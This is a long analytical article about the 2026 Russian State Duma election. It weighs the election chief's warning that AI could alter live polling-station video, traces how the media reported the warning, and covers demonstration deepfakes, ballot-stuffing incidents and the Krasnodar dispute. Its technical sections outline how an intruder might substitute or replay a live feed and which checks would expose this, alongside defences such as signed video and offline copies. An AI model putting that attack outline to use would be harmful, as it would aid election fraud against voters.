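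- **People had already used AI to fake election images and video.** One old clip would be enough to support this, but the commission has not published any.
- **The technique had reached a new level.** By the new level she meant live alteration itself, so this claim is only as good as the next one. General progress in AI video makes it sound plausible without proving it.
- **AI can change a live picture so that a person seems to act differently.** This is a claim about what is possible, and a demonstration on a test camera would go a long way towards settling it.
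- **Someone would have to get in first.** This makes the warning largely one about network security. If no intruder can reach the video, it matters much less how good the AI is.

Pamfilova did not say that anyone had altered a live picture, and she named no suspect, region or polling station. The word "attackers" in the reports comes from the journalists' opening lines. Her quoted words mention an intrusion but not who would carry it out. She also did not say whether the target would be the camera, the connection or the service portal.

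Her example covers two different frauds. Someone could make an honest official appear to stuff ballots, which would discredit the vote, or make an official who is stuffing ballots appear to sit still, which would hide the fraud. The people committing fraud have the most reason to hide it, and they may have friends with legitimate access to the system. Such an insider would not need an "unauthorised intrusion", so her description leaves out one of the more worrying possibilities.

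It is also unclear whom the altered picture would fool. There was no open webcast, so the live audience was mainly election officials, party staff and approved observers. To reach ordinary voters, an attacker would have had to save the altered video and publish it as a clip, and making a fake clip from scratch would have been far easier. Someone hiding real fraud would have more reason to deceive the officials watching the screens than someone trying to make it look as if fraud had occurred.

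Pamfilova switched on the commission's video wall that same evening, so she evidently did not see the danger as a reason to distrust the cameras.

### How the headlines changed the warning

RT had the story at 12:25, and other outlets followed over the next two hours. The business newspaper Vedomosti also carried it that day. These are their headlines, in translation:

| Outlet | Moscow time | Headline |
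|---|---|---|
| RT | 12:25 | Pamfilova warned of a new level of deepfakes at the elections |
| Mamrov, Vesti | 12:51 | Election commission explained how fraudsters swap broadcasts from a polling station |
| Lenta.ru | 12:53 | Pamfilova spoke of the probability of live deepfakes |
| Stepunin, parliament's newspaper | 13:26 | Pamfilova warned of the substitution of polling-station broadcasts using AI |
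| Zvezda | 14:25 | Pamfilova warned of AI fakes in the State Duma election |
| Vedomosti | Same day | Pamfilova warned of deepfakes during the elections |

Vesti's headline went furthest beyond what Pamfilova said. It used the present tense to describe fraudsters swapping broadcasts, as if this were already happening and the commission had worked out their method. Pamfilova had described something that could happen, and she had not explained how anyone would do it. Mamrov's article is more careful, with "can" in both the subheading and the first sentence, but many people read only the main headline.

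Lenta.ru's wording is harder to judge because *veroyatnost*, the Russian word in its headline, can mean either a mere possibility or a real likelihood. Pamfilova had not given any odds.

Pamfilova said that the technology was reaching a new level now, but RT and Vedomosti changed the timing in their summaries. RT wrote that deepfakes "may" reach that level in the coming election and be used to alter live broadcasts, and Vedomosti also tied the danger to the Duma vote. That reading is natural, since her speech was about the vote, but it turns a statement about what AI can do into something closer to a forecast for the next three days.

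Reports most often dropped Pamfilova's condition that somebody must first break into the system. Stepunin, Mamrov and Lenta.ru kept it in the quotation, but it is missing from all six headlines and from the summaries by RT and Vedomosti. Two days later the news site Life.ru briefly repeated the warning, also without the condition, saying that modern technology makes it possible to change what is happening on polling-station video in real time. A reader who saw only these short versions would have learned that AI can alter the live pictures, but not that this requires a break-in.

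### The briefing on 19 September

On the second day of voting, Pamfilova spoke about deepfakes again at a briefing on the election's progress. RT reported at 11:21 that she had called the danger from AI-made deepfakes "very high". Vesti, Life.ru and the Tatarstan news agency Tatar-inform quote her differently, as saying that the production of deepfakes with AI was "really a danger and a threat". She may have said both, or RT may have reworded her remark.

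She then showed the Kanye West clip. Moskva 24 had reported this by 12:09. The outlets name different characters, which can give the impression that there were several videos. Ananyeva's report for Vesti mentions West, an alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus, while Lenta.ru mentions West, an alien and the Joker. Tatar-inform lists all four. The characters come to a polling station to vote, and none of these reports describes them stuffing ballots or breaking any other rule.

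Pamfilova called the clip "chistaya virtualnaya lazha", roughly "pure virtual nonsense" (*lazha* is slang for something bogus or worthless). She added that it was useful to see what the human mind had achieved, since it was "digging itself the deepest of pits". According to Ananyeva, Pamfilova hoped that humanity would not collapse and would "come to its senses in time".

Life.ru made this last thought sound more like a policy. It paraphrased Pamfilova as hoping that people would recognise the consequences of such technology and prevent its uncontrolled spread. The words Ananyeva quotes are vaguer and gloomier. They concern AI and humanity in general and contain no proposal for the commission or lawmakers.

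Pamfilova also said that day that various kinds of deepfakes were spreading in the election and that their number would grow. RIA Novosti published the claim at 14:58 as a one-sentence news flash, and Ananyeva reported it an hour later from the commission's information centre. In Life.ru's version, election commissions were already coming across such material. None of the three reports gives a number, a place or an example of a deepfake made to deceive voters. Her prediction is easy to accept, but her claim that deepfakes were already spreading needed at least one example to support it.

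### The St Petersburg clip

The example that did accompany Pamfilova's claim was a joke deepfake of Maxim Meiksin, chair of the St Petersburg election commission. The commission's staff made it to show what Pamfilova called the "potential possibility" of manipulation with AI. Life.ru reported that in the video Meiksin runs into digital doubles of himself, ranging from a teenager to a pensioner. The local news site Piter.TV adds that the doubles appear at a polling station. Meiksin said he liked the video but denied having any part in making it.

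This is a better demonstration than the West clip in that it shows AI can put a real official, whom some local voters would recognise, into a scene that never took place. That is close to what someone would need to frame a particular election worker.

Piter.TV also reports that Meiksin's commission in St Petersburg had not come across any real deepfakes during the campaign. This doesn't contradict Pamfilova, who was speaking about the whole country, and the commission may have said it before voting began. But if deepfakes about the vote had been common, St Petersburg would have been a likely place to find some, because it is Russia's second-largest city and its commission was actively interested in the problem.

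Meiksin had been preparing voters for doubtful videos for several days. On 15 September he appeared in an episode of the series "Antifake", in which he and some experts reviewed claims about electoral violations. They rejected, among others, the claim that a person could push a whole bundle of ballots into a box. According to Piter.TV, Meiksin said that the slot in the transparent box lets through no more than two ballots at a time, that officials seal the box before voting, and that commission members, observers and cameras watch it.

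The narrow slot is a fair reason to doubt a video in which a thick wad of paper drops into such a box, but it does not rule out ballot stuffing. Somebody can feed ballots in one or two at a time, as the woman in the Lyubertsy footage seemed to do in 2018. The other safeguards depend on people being willing to report what they see.

In the same episode Meiksin said digital tools can change the content of a video and create a false impression of events. He asked people to check clips against official sources before drawing conclusions. That is sensible advice for an anonymous clip with no date or address, but it works less well when the clip accuses election officials, because the official source is then a party to the dispute. Meiksin also said his commission planned to use special software to tell original videos from AI-made ones, according to Life.ru. Such software could help with a clip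 like the one his staff made, but not with a staged video.

### Who made the Kanye West clip

The West clip and the St Petersburg clip are separate videos, although both feature a pensioner. In the West clip the pensioner is a woman with a hippopotamus, while in the St Petersburg clip the pensioner is one of Meiksin's doubles. Life.ru's article on the St Petersburg joke confirms that the clips are different, referring to the West video as "another" AI-made clip that Pamfilova had shown. She may have discussed both at the same briefing, because although most articles on the St Petersburg clip date from the middle of the afternoon or later, the one in the weekly Argumenty i Fakty is timed at 12:49.

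Vesti, Life.ru, Lenta.ru and Tatar-inform all describe the West clip without saying who made it, and none of them reports that it had circulated before Pamfilova showed it.

The picture credits show where outlets found their images, not who made the video. Vesti credits its picture to the election commission's page on the social network VK, but this doesn't establish that the commission made the video. Piter.TV gives a similar credit for the picture in its story about the St Petersburg clip, which Meiksin's staff made. Lenta.ru took its frame from TASS. Life.ru illustrated the AI-made video with a picture that its own newsroom had generated with ChatGPT.

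A very similar clip had appeared three days earlier. Meduza's *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott’s ‘Alien’* (2026) describes a video that the Telegram channel Voyna s Feykami ("War on Fakes") posted before the election. It shows the actor Leonardo DiCaprio, with six fingers on one hand, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and the monster from *Alien* dropping ballots into a box. A voice-over warns that videos of apparent violations may be AI-generated. In the post, the channel told readers to rely "only on official sources". By the evening of 16 September, the clip had more than 100,000 views and several other channels had shared it.

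Voyna s Feykami belongs to Dialog, a nonprofit that the Moscow authorities set up in 2019. Meduza and two other Russian outlets found in a joint 2023 investigation that Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of the presidential administration, oversees Dialog for the Kremlin. They also obtained Dialog's internal guidelines for debunking stories. Under these guidelines, employees who have no grounds for refuting a story should discredit its source, point out that it has no photographs or video, or suggest who might benefit from it. This record is relevant because the channel was asking voters to doubt videos of ballot stuffing in particular.

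Dialog could have made the West clip as well. Both clips make the same joke, with famous people and an alien turning up at a Russian polling station, and their dates are close. This is only weak evidence of a link, because Meduza's article does not mention West, the casts differ apart from the alien, and a joke that had already reached 100,000 views was easy to copy. The commission, a contractor or an ordinary internet user could equally have made the video.

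Who made the clip, and why, would affect its value as evidence about the election. If officials or their partners made it as a demonstration, it is no evidence that anyone hostile was spreading deepfakes. If a stranger posted it as a joke, it shows that AI videos about the vote were circulating, but it was hardly an attempt to mislead people.

### What an absurd clip can show

The West clip supports the modest point that anyone with a video generator can now fabricate a scene in a polling station, discarding failed attempts until one looks right.

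Even so, an obviously absurd video is a poor test of whether a fake would convince people, because no viewer would wonder whether a hippopotamus really went to vote. A realistic clip of a woman slipping extra ballots into a box would have been more instructive, but also more dangerous, since someone could have cut off the label and passed it around as genuine. It was therefore reasonable for an election official to choose a ridiculous example.

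But the clip has almost no bearing on the warning of 17 September. Its maker could take their time and invent the whole room. Someone attempting to replace live video has to keep up with whatever real people do next, and also needs the intrusion Pamfilova mentioned that day. A generator that makes excellent finished clips can still give its user no access to the commission's video network.

Pamfilova spoke on 19 September about the production of deepfakes, and the reports do not quote her as calling the West clip proof of live substitution. News sites, however, paired examples of deepfakes with the harder claim of live substitution. Life.ru ended its story about the clip with a reminder that AI can change polling-station video in real time, and Ananyeva added a similar reminder to her article on the St Petersburg joke.

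Technicians could also have safely demonstrated the harder claim by pointing a camera at a volunteer in the commission's information centre and altering the volunteer's image on the video wall while journalists watched both. Neither Vesti nor Life.ru reports that the commission tried this.

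## What it would take to replace a live picture from a polling station

By the autumn of 2026, software could alter live video as fast as an ordinary camera delivers it, so speed would not rule out Pamfilova's scenario. But an attacker would first need the "unauthorised intrusion" that she gives as a condition in Mamrov's quotation, and would have to reach the picture before anyone stored a clean copy. They would then have to make a person in the picture appear to do something they had not done, without contradicting what other people in the room could see or count.

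### From the camera to the screen

Four days before the voting, АПИ-Урал published Rostelecom's account of how the picture travels through its network in Sverdlovsk region. IP cameras, which send video over a data network, film the officials' desks, the ballot boxes, the places where voters receive ballots, the sealed bags and the final count. An encoder, normally inside the camera, compresses the picture, which then travels over "protected" channels to the service portal and to a large screen at a public observation centre in Yekaterinburg. Rostelecom also has data centres around the country, and its staff watch for broken cameras and interruptions.

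Where someone alters the picture determines who sees the false version and whether a true one survives. If they alter it inside the camera, before the encoder passes it on, every viewer sees the false version and every recording contains it. That would be the most complete deception, but it would cover only one camera.

The video is already compressed when it reaches the network, so an attacker there would have to decompress it, alter it and compress it again without a visible break. Rostelecom does not explain what it means by "protected". If the video is encrypted all the way from the camera to the portal, an attacker who taps the line gets nothing usable and has to control the camera or the portal instead. A recorder at the polling station would still hold the original.

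One intrusion at the portal or a data centre might affect the pictures from many stations. It might also change what only some viewers see, so that their colleagues elsewhere see something different. Altering the picture on a single screen, such as the video wall in the commission's information centre, would fool only the people in front of it.

### Keeping pace with the camera

Most current AI video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture is left. An ordinary generator works on a whole clip at once, so the end of the clip can influence the beginning. This is impossible with live video because the later frames do not exist yet. According to the company Decart, its live system MirageLSD produces one frame at a time, using a few frames it has already produced, the newest frame from the camera and a written instruction. Each new frame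 then becomes part of the input for the next.

If a polling-station camera sends 25 frames a second, software that replaces the picture live has to finish a frame every 40 milliseconds on average. Faking an act that lasts 30 seconds takes 750 frames. Replacing the picture for a 12-hour voting day takes 1,080,000 frames, and replacing it from the opening of the polls on Friday to their close on Sunday, nights included, takes 5.4 million.

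Small shortfalls in speed add up over such a run. A system that produces 24 frames a second for a 25-frame feed is 1.2 seconds behind after half a minute, which hardly matters, but nearly half an hour behind after 12 hours unless it skips frames. Many security cameras send fewer than 25 frames a second, which would make the attacker's job easier.

The 40 milliseconds are a budget for each frame and don't limit the delay. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang et al., 2026) explains the difference with a model that makes 30 frames in one batch every second. The model runs at 30 frames a second, but its user waits a full second for any response. The paper aims for a delay below 50 milliseconds because people steering something on a screen start to notice delays at about that point. An official watching a polling station on a video wall isn't steering anything. A steady delay of a second or two would look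 like ordinary network lag, so live substitution is less demanding in this respect than a video game.

Developers had more or less met the frame budget by 2025. Decart reported that MirageLSD needed less than 40 milliseconds a frame and ran at 24 frames a second. The press reported slower speeds. PetaPixel's *Mirage is the World’s First AI Video That Can Transform Live Footage* (2025) gives 20 frames a second with a delay of roughly 100 milliseconds, and The Decoder's *Decart launches MirageLSD an AI model that transforms live video feeds* also gives 20, at a resolution of 768 by 432. That resolution is low by current standards but possibly good enough for one tile on a video wall.

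*StreamDiffusionV2* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for restyling live video. The system reached 58 frames a second at 512 by 512 pixels, using a large model on four H100 data-centre processors. In a separate test on a single H100, the average delay was 357 milliseconds, and 0.2 percent of the output arrived more than a second late. If the same share of frames were late at a polling station, 12 hours of video at 25 frames a second would contain about 2,160 late frames, and a 30-second act would contain one or two.

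Self Forcing, a 2025 model that generates video from text, was slower. Chou and colleagues found that each step took 717 milliseconds once the model's memory of earlier frames was full. Each step produces 12 frames, so the model generates about 17 frames a second. The group's own smaller model takes 36 milliseconds to produce a step of four frames, at 832 by 480 pixels on one B200, a newer data-centre processor. A camera running at 25 frames a second takes 160 milliseconds to capture four frames.

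Systems can also maintain these speeds outside short laboratory tests. *Runway Characters* (2026), which describes a commercial service that generates a talking character during a live conversation, reports a sustained 24.5 frames a second in five-minute benchmark sessions. Only 0.55 percent of the service's sessions averaged 23.5 or less. Slow generation therefore stops very few attackers who can rent the right hardware, at least for one camera.

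### A new face is easier than a new act

Replacing a face takes far less computing than inventing a scene, because the camera already supplies the pose, light, background and movement. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) limited an existing face-swapping model to an enlarged area around the face, 39 percent of the picture. This cut the computation from 8,900 to 2,200 trillion operations with little loss of quality. Their own system builds on this and swaps faces in streaming video at 20 frames a second on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers.

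With a tool like that, an attacker could put a stranger's face on an official who is stuffing ballots, or an official's face on a stranger doing the same. A real person would still have to stuff the ballots, though, and each face is very small in a wide view of a polling station.

Other systems make whatever edit a written instruction specifies. *SANA-Streaming* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 frames a second at 1280 by 704 pixels on one RTX 5090, another home graphics card. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports only 14.5 frames a second for the public release of SANA-Streaming. The JoyAI editor, which is much larger, runs at about 30 frames a second at 1280 by 720 on one B200. It processes eight frames at a time, taking 266 milliseconds for each group. A camera at 25 frames a second takes 320 milliseconds to deliver eight frames, so the editor would keep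 up.

Pamfilova described a person "doing something completely different", but most live editors are designed to preserve a person's movements. Zhao and colleagues define the task as changing a video while preserving the motion and everything else the instruction doesn't cover. *EditaLive! Unified Character Video Editing for Live Streaming* (2026) describes a system that changes how a person looks but keeps their movements and expressions. Such software could give an election worker a different jacket, but it would tend to leave the worker's hand where it was, and faking ballot stuffing requires moving the hand to the box.

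Whole-scene generators can invent movement. Chou and colleagues sped up two such models to just over 50 milliseconds a step on eight B200 GPUs. One model follows camera movements and the other responds to simulated physical forces. *ABot-World-0* (2026) reports up to 16 frames a second at 720p on a single desktop graphics card, with 1.2 seconds between a user's action and the first frame that shows it. Both projects generate an artificial world to explore. An attacker would have to place an invented action inside a real room, in front of real people who keep moving, which is harder.

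EditaLive handles appearance separately from motion and can transfer an edit between characters, so in principle an actor could instead perform the act elsewhere while software makes them look like the official. The attacker would still have to fit the result into the picture of the room.

The quality scores are also a reason for caution. Xiao and colleagues tested live editors on one-minute videos and scored the results automatically, out of a best mark of 5. Their system averaged 3.30, and none of the four rivals got above 1.71. It scored 3.10 for adding things to a picture, as faking ballot stuffing would require, and 2.99 for removing them, as hiding it would require. It did better at changing something already in the picture, scoring 4.09. An inattentive viewer looking at a small tile might miss a flaw that lowers a system's score in such a test, but an investigator with the recording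 would have time to look for it.

### A fixed camera is a hard test

A live system feeds its output back into itself, including its mistakes. In Decart's example, one frame has a shadow slightly out of place, the next frame inherits it and adds another error, and after a few seconds most models begin to drift towards incoherence. Feng and colleagues note that Self Forcing and similar models were trained on clips of five to ten seconds and stay coherent only for about that long. Decart says it trained MirageLSD on deliberately damaged frames so that it would correct such errors, and that the model can run indefinitely.

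A motionless room was the worst case for the video model Self Forcing. *StableWorld* (2026) found that the model's output clearly collapsed when the view stayed the same and little happened in it, but rarely did when the scene kept changing. *Training-Free Predictive Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Few-Step Autoregressive Video Diffusion* (2026) shows a similar failure, in which the colours of a largely static scene drifted far from where they began. Its method of reusing the parts that do not change cut the measured drift late in that video from 0.92 to 0.15.

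The usual quality scores can miss this problem. *SNF-Bench* (Minar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested generated fixed-camera videos, one and two minutes long, and measured separately whether the moving parts, such as a river, kept moving and whether the rest stayed still. Two of the one-minute videos got almost the same score for overall motion, although the background drifted more than ten times as much in one as in the other. Most of the scenes showed water, so the exact results may not carry over to a room full of people, but a wall that slowly slid sideways would be just as suspicious in a polling station.

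The obvious remedy is to leave the real background unchanged. Luo and colleagues blend the new face into the original frame, so the walls come straight from the camera. *LiveEdit* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recomputes only the part of the picture that the edit affects and reuses earlier results for the rest. Its reported speed is 12.66 frames a second, about half of what the example needs, but it confines most of the drift to the edited area.

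Luo and colleagues report stable face swaps for up to ten minutes, but a voting day lasts 12 hours. Someone who wants to show 30 seconds of false ballot stuffing can stop well before the drift shows. They then have to return to the real picture when the real official is standing where the false one was, or the official will appear to jump.

### What the rest of the room would give away

In 2012 each polling station had two cameras. Where both cover the same spot, an attacker has to show the same act from a second angle at the same instant, or block the second camera. The 750 frames become 1,500, and any mismatch between the two pictures is easy to demonstrate afterwards. Even with one camera, if a voter passes in front of the altered official, the software must decide which parts of the official to hide, then redraw them correctly when the voter has gone.

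The paper ballots are harder to fake than the picture. If a false picture shows an official adding 50 ballots, those ballots will not be in the transparent box or the count. The commission could check this at the station that evening.

Editing the video to hide ballot stuffing also leaves a trace, because hiding the act is much easier than hiding the result from someone who counts voters. Erasing an official who put in 300 extra ballots would not change the tally sheet, so a volunteer's count of voters in the video would still be 300 below the official total. To hide the discrepancy, the attacker would have to add 300 fake voters over many hours of video, each walking in, collecting a ballot and leaving.

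Observers in the room can say that an event on the screen never happened. Their evidence is weaker if they were looking elsewhere, and most have gone home by night. All these checks also work only if someone makes them, and a false picture can do damage in the hours before then.

### Cheaper ways to deceive

For most purposes, an attacker has no need of real-time AI:

| Method | Access it needs | Who sees it first | What could expose it |
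|---|---|---|---|
| Altering live video with AI | The camera, network or portal | Officials, party staff and approved observers | A second camera, a stored original, the ballots |
| Replaying old video as live | The same | The same | The clock, the daylight, the level of ballots in the box |
| Blocking or disconnecting the camera | The room | The same | The missing picture |
| Posting a staged or AI-made clip as a "leak" | None | The public | The official recording, details of the room, witnesses |

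A replay needs no generated frames and works best at night, when a locked room with sealed bags looks much the same from one hour to the next. During the day, it would soon show the wrong voters. An attacker could also prepare a short false scene in advance, discard the bad attempts and insert the best one when the room was quiet. That still requires an intrusion, but it removes the 40-millisecond limit and most of the drift.

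Blocking the camera's view is even cruder. The camera in Rostov filmed two women doing it, but loosening a cable at the right moment is much easier to pass off as an accident.

Anyone who wants to persuade the public that fraud took place would do best to post a clip made like the Kanye West video that Москва 24 reported or the joke deepfake in Ananyeva's article, but with less remarkable people in it.

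The closed portal makes it more attractive to circulate a fake clip instead of replacing the live picture. In 2026, most people could see footage from the portal only through a leak or an official release, so a clip of unclear origin was less suspicious than it would have been in 2018. Replacing the live picture would first require fooling officials and approved viewers, who can phone the polling station to check.

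Live substitution has one advantage over a posted clip. If an attacker alters the feed before the system records it, the official copy will contain the false scene too. The attacker could then leak the clip, and the authorities' own archive would appear to confirm it. This is the strongest reason to take Pamfilova's scenario seriously, and the defence against it is a copy that the attacker cannot reach.

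### People who already have access

Installers handle the cameras, telecoms staff run the lines, administrators manage the portal and precinct officials work in the same room as the equipment. Any of them might help replace the picture for money, under orders or out of loyalty to a party.

Insiders with something to hide also have the simplest options. They can turn a camera slightly, block it, report a technical fault or lose a recording. Live AI editing makes sense for them only if a missing picture would cause more trouble than a false one, for example because someone at the information centre is watching that station closely. Outsiders who want to discredit the election would have little reason to attempt it, unless they wanted to publicise the break-in itself.

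An insider can also defeat some of the defences. Encrypting the connection does not protect the video from an administrator at the end of it, and if only the commission may hold the recordings, the originals stay with the people whom a genuine recording might embarrass.

### Signatures, copies and detectors

**Signed video** is the most direct defence against changes made to the video on the network or at the portal. The camera calculates a short code, called a hash, from each frame and signs it with a secret key stored inside the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, and an attacker without the secret key cannot sign the new one. If the signature also covers the time and order of the frames, the check will reveal replayed or missing footage.

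ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for security cameras, has a specification for signing video in the camera. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record of origin and later edits to a file. ONVIF's specification fits a continuous stream from a polling station, whereas C2PA is more useful once somebody cuts a clip from that stream and publishes it. Websites and messaging apps can strip a C2PA record from a file, so a missing record doesn't prove that a clip is fake.

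A signature shows only that nobody has changed the video since the camera signed it. A camera will sign a staged scene, and an attacker who controls the camera can alter the picture before signing. Ordinary compression for a video wall also changes the frames, so the system has to keep the signed original for verification. A whistleblower who leaked that original could prove it was genuine, which some election officials might not like.

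**Separate copies** work without any special standard. A recorder in the polling station, kept off the network, would preserve the true picture if someone later altered the stream. The commission's rule of keeping recordings for at least a year helps only if the stored version was saved before the alteration. Giving copies to rival parties would also protect against insiders. If privacy is a concern, the commission could publish a hash of each hour's recording the same day and keep the video private. Anyone who later obtained the recording could confirm that it was the same file.

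A telephone call is easier than either. An official who doubts a picture can call the person in it and ask them to hold up a number made up on the spot. Previously recorded video fails this test immediately, but software that alters only part of a live picture may pass it.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested a related method on two live face-swapping programs by asking six people to perform gestures for a camera. They took a median of one second longer when a swap was running. The delay alone separated fake from genuine sessions only moderately well, with a score of 0.65 where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Covering part of the face raised the score to 0.80. On a polling-station network, someone would first have to measure each camera's normal delay, because a slow connection could easily add a second.

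**Deepfake detectors** look for traces that generation leaves in a picture. They work poorly on surveillance video because compression removes fine detail and the faces are small. They may also miss pictures from generators they weren't trained on. A fixed camera helps, since the software can compare the walls and furniture with earlier frames. Minar and colleagues' measures of background drift might be useful for this, but they designed them to compare generators and did not test them for detecting forgeries.

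Scale is another problem. If software checked the video from 43,000 commissions once an hour over a 12-hour day and wrongly raised the alarm once in every thousand checks, it would produce 516 false alarms a day. A detector is more useful for examining one disputed clip than for monitoring video from the whole country.

Rostelecom's description of the Sverdlovsk network covers protected channels, backup capacity and restricted access, but mentions neither signatures nor any check for altered pictures. The cameras may still have them, since a company's press release is unlikely to list all its security measures. Backup capacity does not help here, because a spare line can carry a false picture as well as a true one. The detection software that Meiksin's commission planned to use in St Petersburg is for examining clips and need not be connected to the live network. It remains unknown whether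 any polling-station camera in Russia signed its video in September 2026, and the commission could disclose this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

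## What was reported during and after the vote

Between 18 and 20 September 2026, election officials confirmed that people had opened sealed bags of ballots at night and stuffed a ballot box, neither of which required AI. After the results came in, a larger dispute began over whether more than half of United Russia's paper votes were real.

### Queues, safes and ballot boxes

On the first morning, both the federal and the Moscow online voting systems put voters in a "virtual queue". Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) cites experts who attributed the queue to the large number of public-sector employees ordered to vote and report back by midday. The monitoring project Na Ravnykh counted 74 such cases, and an online map of violations had about 217 reports of coercion and administrative abuse. Heavy use would certainly cause a queue, but only the people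 running the servers could confirm where the load came from.

Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Russian service, also listed illegal campaigning, fake observers and manipulation of online voting among the first day's complaints. Polling-station cameras are little help with most of these complaints. For example, an employee who votes because a manager demanded it looks like any other voter on film.

Different problems arose overnight. After each of the first two days of voting, officials move the paper ballots from the box to a numbered, tamper-evident bag and lock the bag in a safe. They count these ballots only after voting ends on the third day.

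In Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia, social media posts alleged that the chair and deputy chair of station 756 had opened the bags during the night of 18 to 19 September. Pamfilova mentioned the posts at a briefing on the 19th, the day she showed the Kanye West clip. Vesti reported that Yevgeny Fyodorov, the head of the regional commission, had confirmed the allegations. He said that the two officials had lost their positions and that the ballots would not count, although they showed no visible signs of falsification. Life.ru's *409 бюллетеней аннулировали после вскрытия сейфа на участке в Якутске* (2026) gives the number of ballots as 409. If nobody had altered them, the people who cast them lost valid votes because of the two officials' actions.

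Fifty ballots disappeared overnight from a polling station in Lipetsk region, south of Moscow, according to Ведомости's *С избирательного участка в Липецкой области исчезли 50 бюллетеней* (2026). Officials in neighbouring Oryol region invalidated 250 ballots because the seal on a box was damaged, according to Ведомости's *ЦИК заявил о признании недействительными 250 бюллетеней в Орловской области* (2026). A damaged seal may mean fraud or careless handling.

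In Russian-annexed Crimea, someone put ballots into a box at station 1138, in the village of Perovo near Simferopol, after the station had closed. Mikhail Malyshev, who heads Crimea's election commission, said no paperwork accounted for the ballots and his commission had received no complaint, according to the regional news site Yuzhny Federalny. During a live link-up with the Central Election Commission, he said analysis of video footage had established that the stuffing "really was carried out". Officials sealed the box and planned to invalidate its votes, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported.

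Pamfilova said she was sure the measures would be the toughest possible and called it "the first and last case" in Crimea, though she could not have known it was the last. A camera had recorded the incident, and officials believed the footage.

### Live substitution and the word "deepfake"

Live substitution does not appear in any of these cases. Vesti's report on Yakutsk and Govorit Moskva's on Crimea describe people handling real ballots, and neither mentions an altered picture or an intrusion into the video network. Pamfilova said on 19 September that deepfakes were spreading in the election, but the reports of her remarks gave no example of live substitution.

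This is weak evidence that nobody tried it. A few incidents cannot represent more than 40,000 commissions with live video, and a successful substitution might leave nothing for a journalist to report. Because the portal was closed, probably only the commission, a party or someone in the room could have discovered one.

Officials in Crimea used the video as proof, and officials in Yakutsk confirmed a claim that had started on social media. They did not dismiss the allegations in either place as deepfakes. The commission handled individual clips similarly in 2016 and 2018, when it usually accepted the evidence and cancelled the votes.

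Pamfilova came closest to dismissing a report in a case from Komi, a republic in the north. Накануне.RU's *50 бюллетеней с готовой отметкой* (2026) reported that people at polling station 62 there found about 50 ballots already marked for one party. The next day, Pamfilova said that ballot stuffing at a station in Komi might be a provocation, according to Lenta.ru. She was probably talking about the same case.

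A person who calls an incident a provocation, rather than calling the evidence fake, accepts that the ballots were there but suggests that someone planted them to discredit the election. To settle that, investigators would need to find out who brought the ballots and why, which they could not do just by comparing the footage with another recording.

### Station 2059 in Krasnodar

The most serious allegation about overnight footage came from Krasnodar, a southern city in a region where people had collectively appealed in June against three-day voting. On the morning of 20 September, an observer reported that someone had opened a safe full of completed ballots during the night at a polling station in the Yubileiny neighbourhood. Caucasian Knot's *The observer reported a violation at the polling station in Krasnodar* (2026) includes a frame from her video, which a Telegram channel had published,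 showing the peeled corner of the safe's paper seal.

Alexander Safronov, secretary of the Communist Party's regional committee and a member of Krasnodar's city council, then gave a fuller account on his Telegram channel, cited in Meduza's *Russia’s Communist Party says half a million votes were ‘stolen’ from it* (2026). In his account, a member of the commission at station 2059, in the same neighbourhood, noticed that someone had forged her signature on the paper seal. Safronov said camera footage showed ballots being swapped overnight. Officials annulled the ballots from the safe and counted only the votes from the last day.

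Meduza does not explain how the party got the footage, or whether Safronov had a copy or was repeating what someone else had seen. The most obvious guess is that it came from the commission member, because the 2021 rules let voting members of a precinct commission watch their own station. The source matters because a copy taken directly from the portal would be much easier to verify than a phone recording of a screen.

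The allegation rests on the video and on physical evidence that an investigator could examine, the peeled paper and the disputed signature. The annulment suggests that officials found something wrong with the safe, but it does not prove that anyone replaced the ballots, since officials in Yakutsk threw out the ballots there just because the bags had been opened.

The Communists received 41.5 percent of the votes that counted at station 2059, United Russia 19.8 percent and New People 19.1 percent, according to Safronov. The official figures for all of Krasnodar Krai were about 60 percent for United Russia and 16 percent for the Communists.

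That contrast comes from one station, which is not enough to show what happened across the region, and the people who vote on the last day are not a random sample of voters. If employers pressed their staff to vote on the first morning, as Russian Election Monitor describes, many of United Russia's votes would have been in the safe. Removing those ballots would lower the party's share even if nobody had tampered with them.

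Safronov also made a much larger claim about the region, saying that the Communists had "about half a million votes stolen" in Krasnodar Krai. Meduza gives no calculation for this figure, and a swap at one station could account for only a tiny part of it. The figure is best read as a party's estimate of its own losses.

Other complaints from the city make widespread problems more plausible, but they don't support his figure. On 19 September, an observer called the police to a different station, No. 2014, over a tenfold discrepancy in its numbers. The next day, an activist complained that observers there would have to look at the marks on ballots from about 10 metres away.

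Members of all four territorial commissions in the city's Prikuban district later filed dissenting opinions about voting outside polling stations. In this kind of voting, officials take a ballot box to voters, so a fixed camera at the polling station could not have filmed it. The members objected to abnormally high turnout and to how quickly officials had supposedly collected the votes, according to Caucasian Knot.

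The Central Election Commission and the regional authorities had already said that the election passed without serious violations. Meduza's account mentions no official who called the station 2059 footage a deepfake. As of early December 2026, there appear to have been no public reports of a police investigation or court case over the alleged swap, so the annulment is the only known official action on the ballots.

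On 20 November the justice ministry put Krasny Temnik, the channel on which Safronov had made his allegations, on its register of foreign agents. The business outlet RBC quotes the ministry's reasons, which included spreading false information about Russia's electoral system, calling for unauthorised protests and sharing material from other foreign agents.

The ministry did not mention station 2059 in that explanation. Safronov suspected that the problem was old posts about people who later became foreign agents, and he rejected the accusation of spreading false information. So the timing alone does not show that the ministry was punishing him for the footage. But his channel had existed since 2017 and had more than 9,900 followers. It regularly reported electoral violations, and the ministry's wording covers that reporting.

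Four days later, Kommersant reported that the regional party's lawyers wanted Safronov to delete the channel. They feared that a labelling mistake or an old post could lead to a prison sentence, or that the ministry would add him personally to the register. He said he was resisting them desperately, although he thought their fears were justified. The party had not yet decided whether to appeal. Deleting the channel would remove his original posts about the election, so readers would have to rely on other people's accounts of them.

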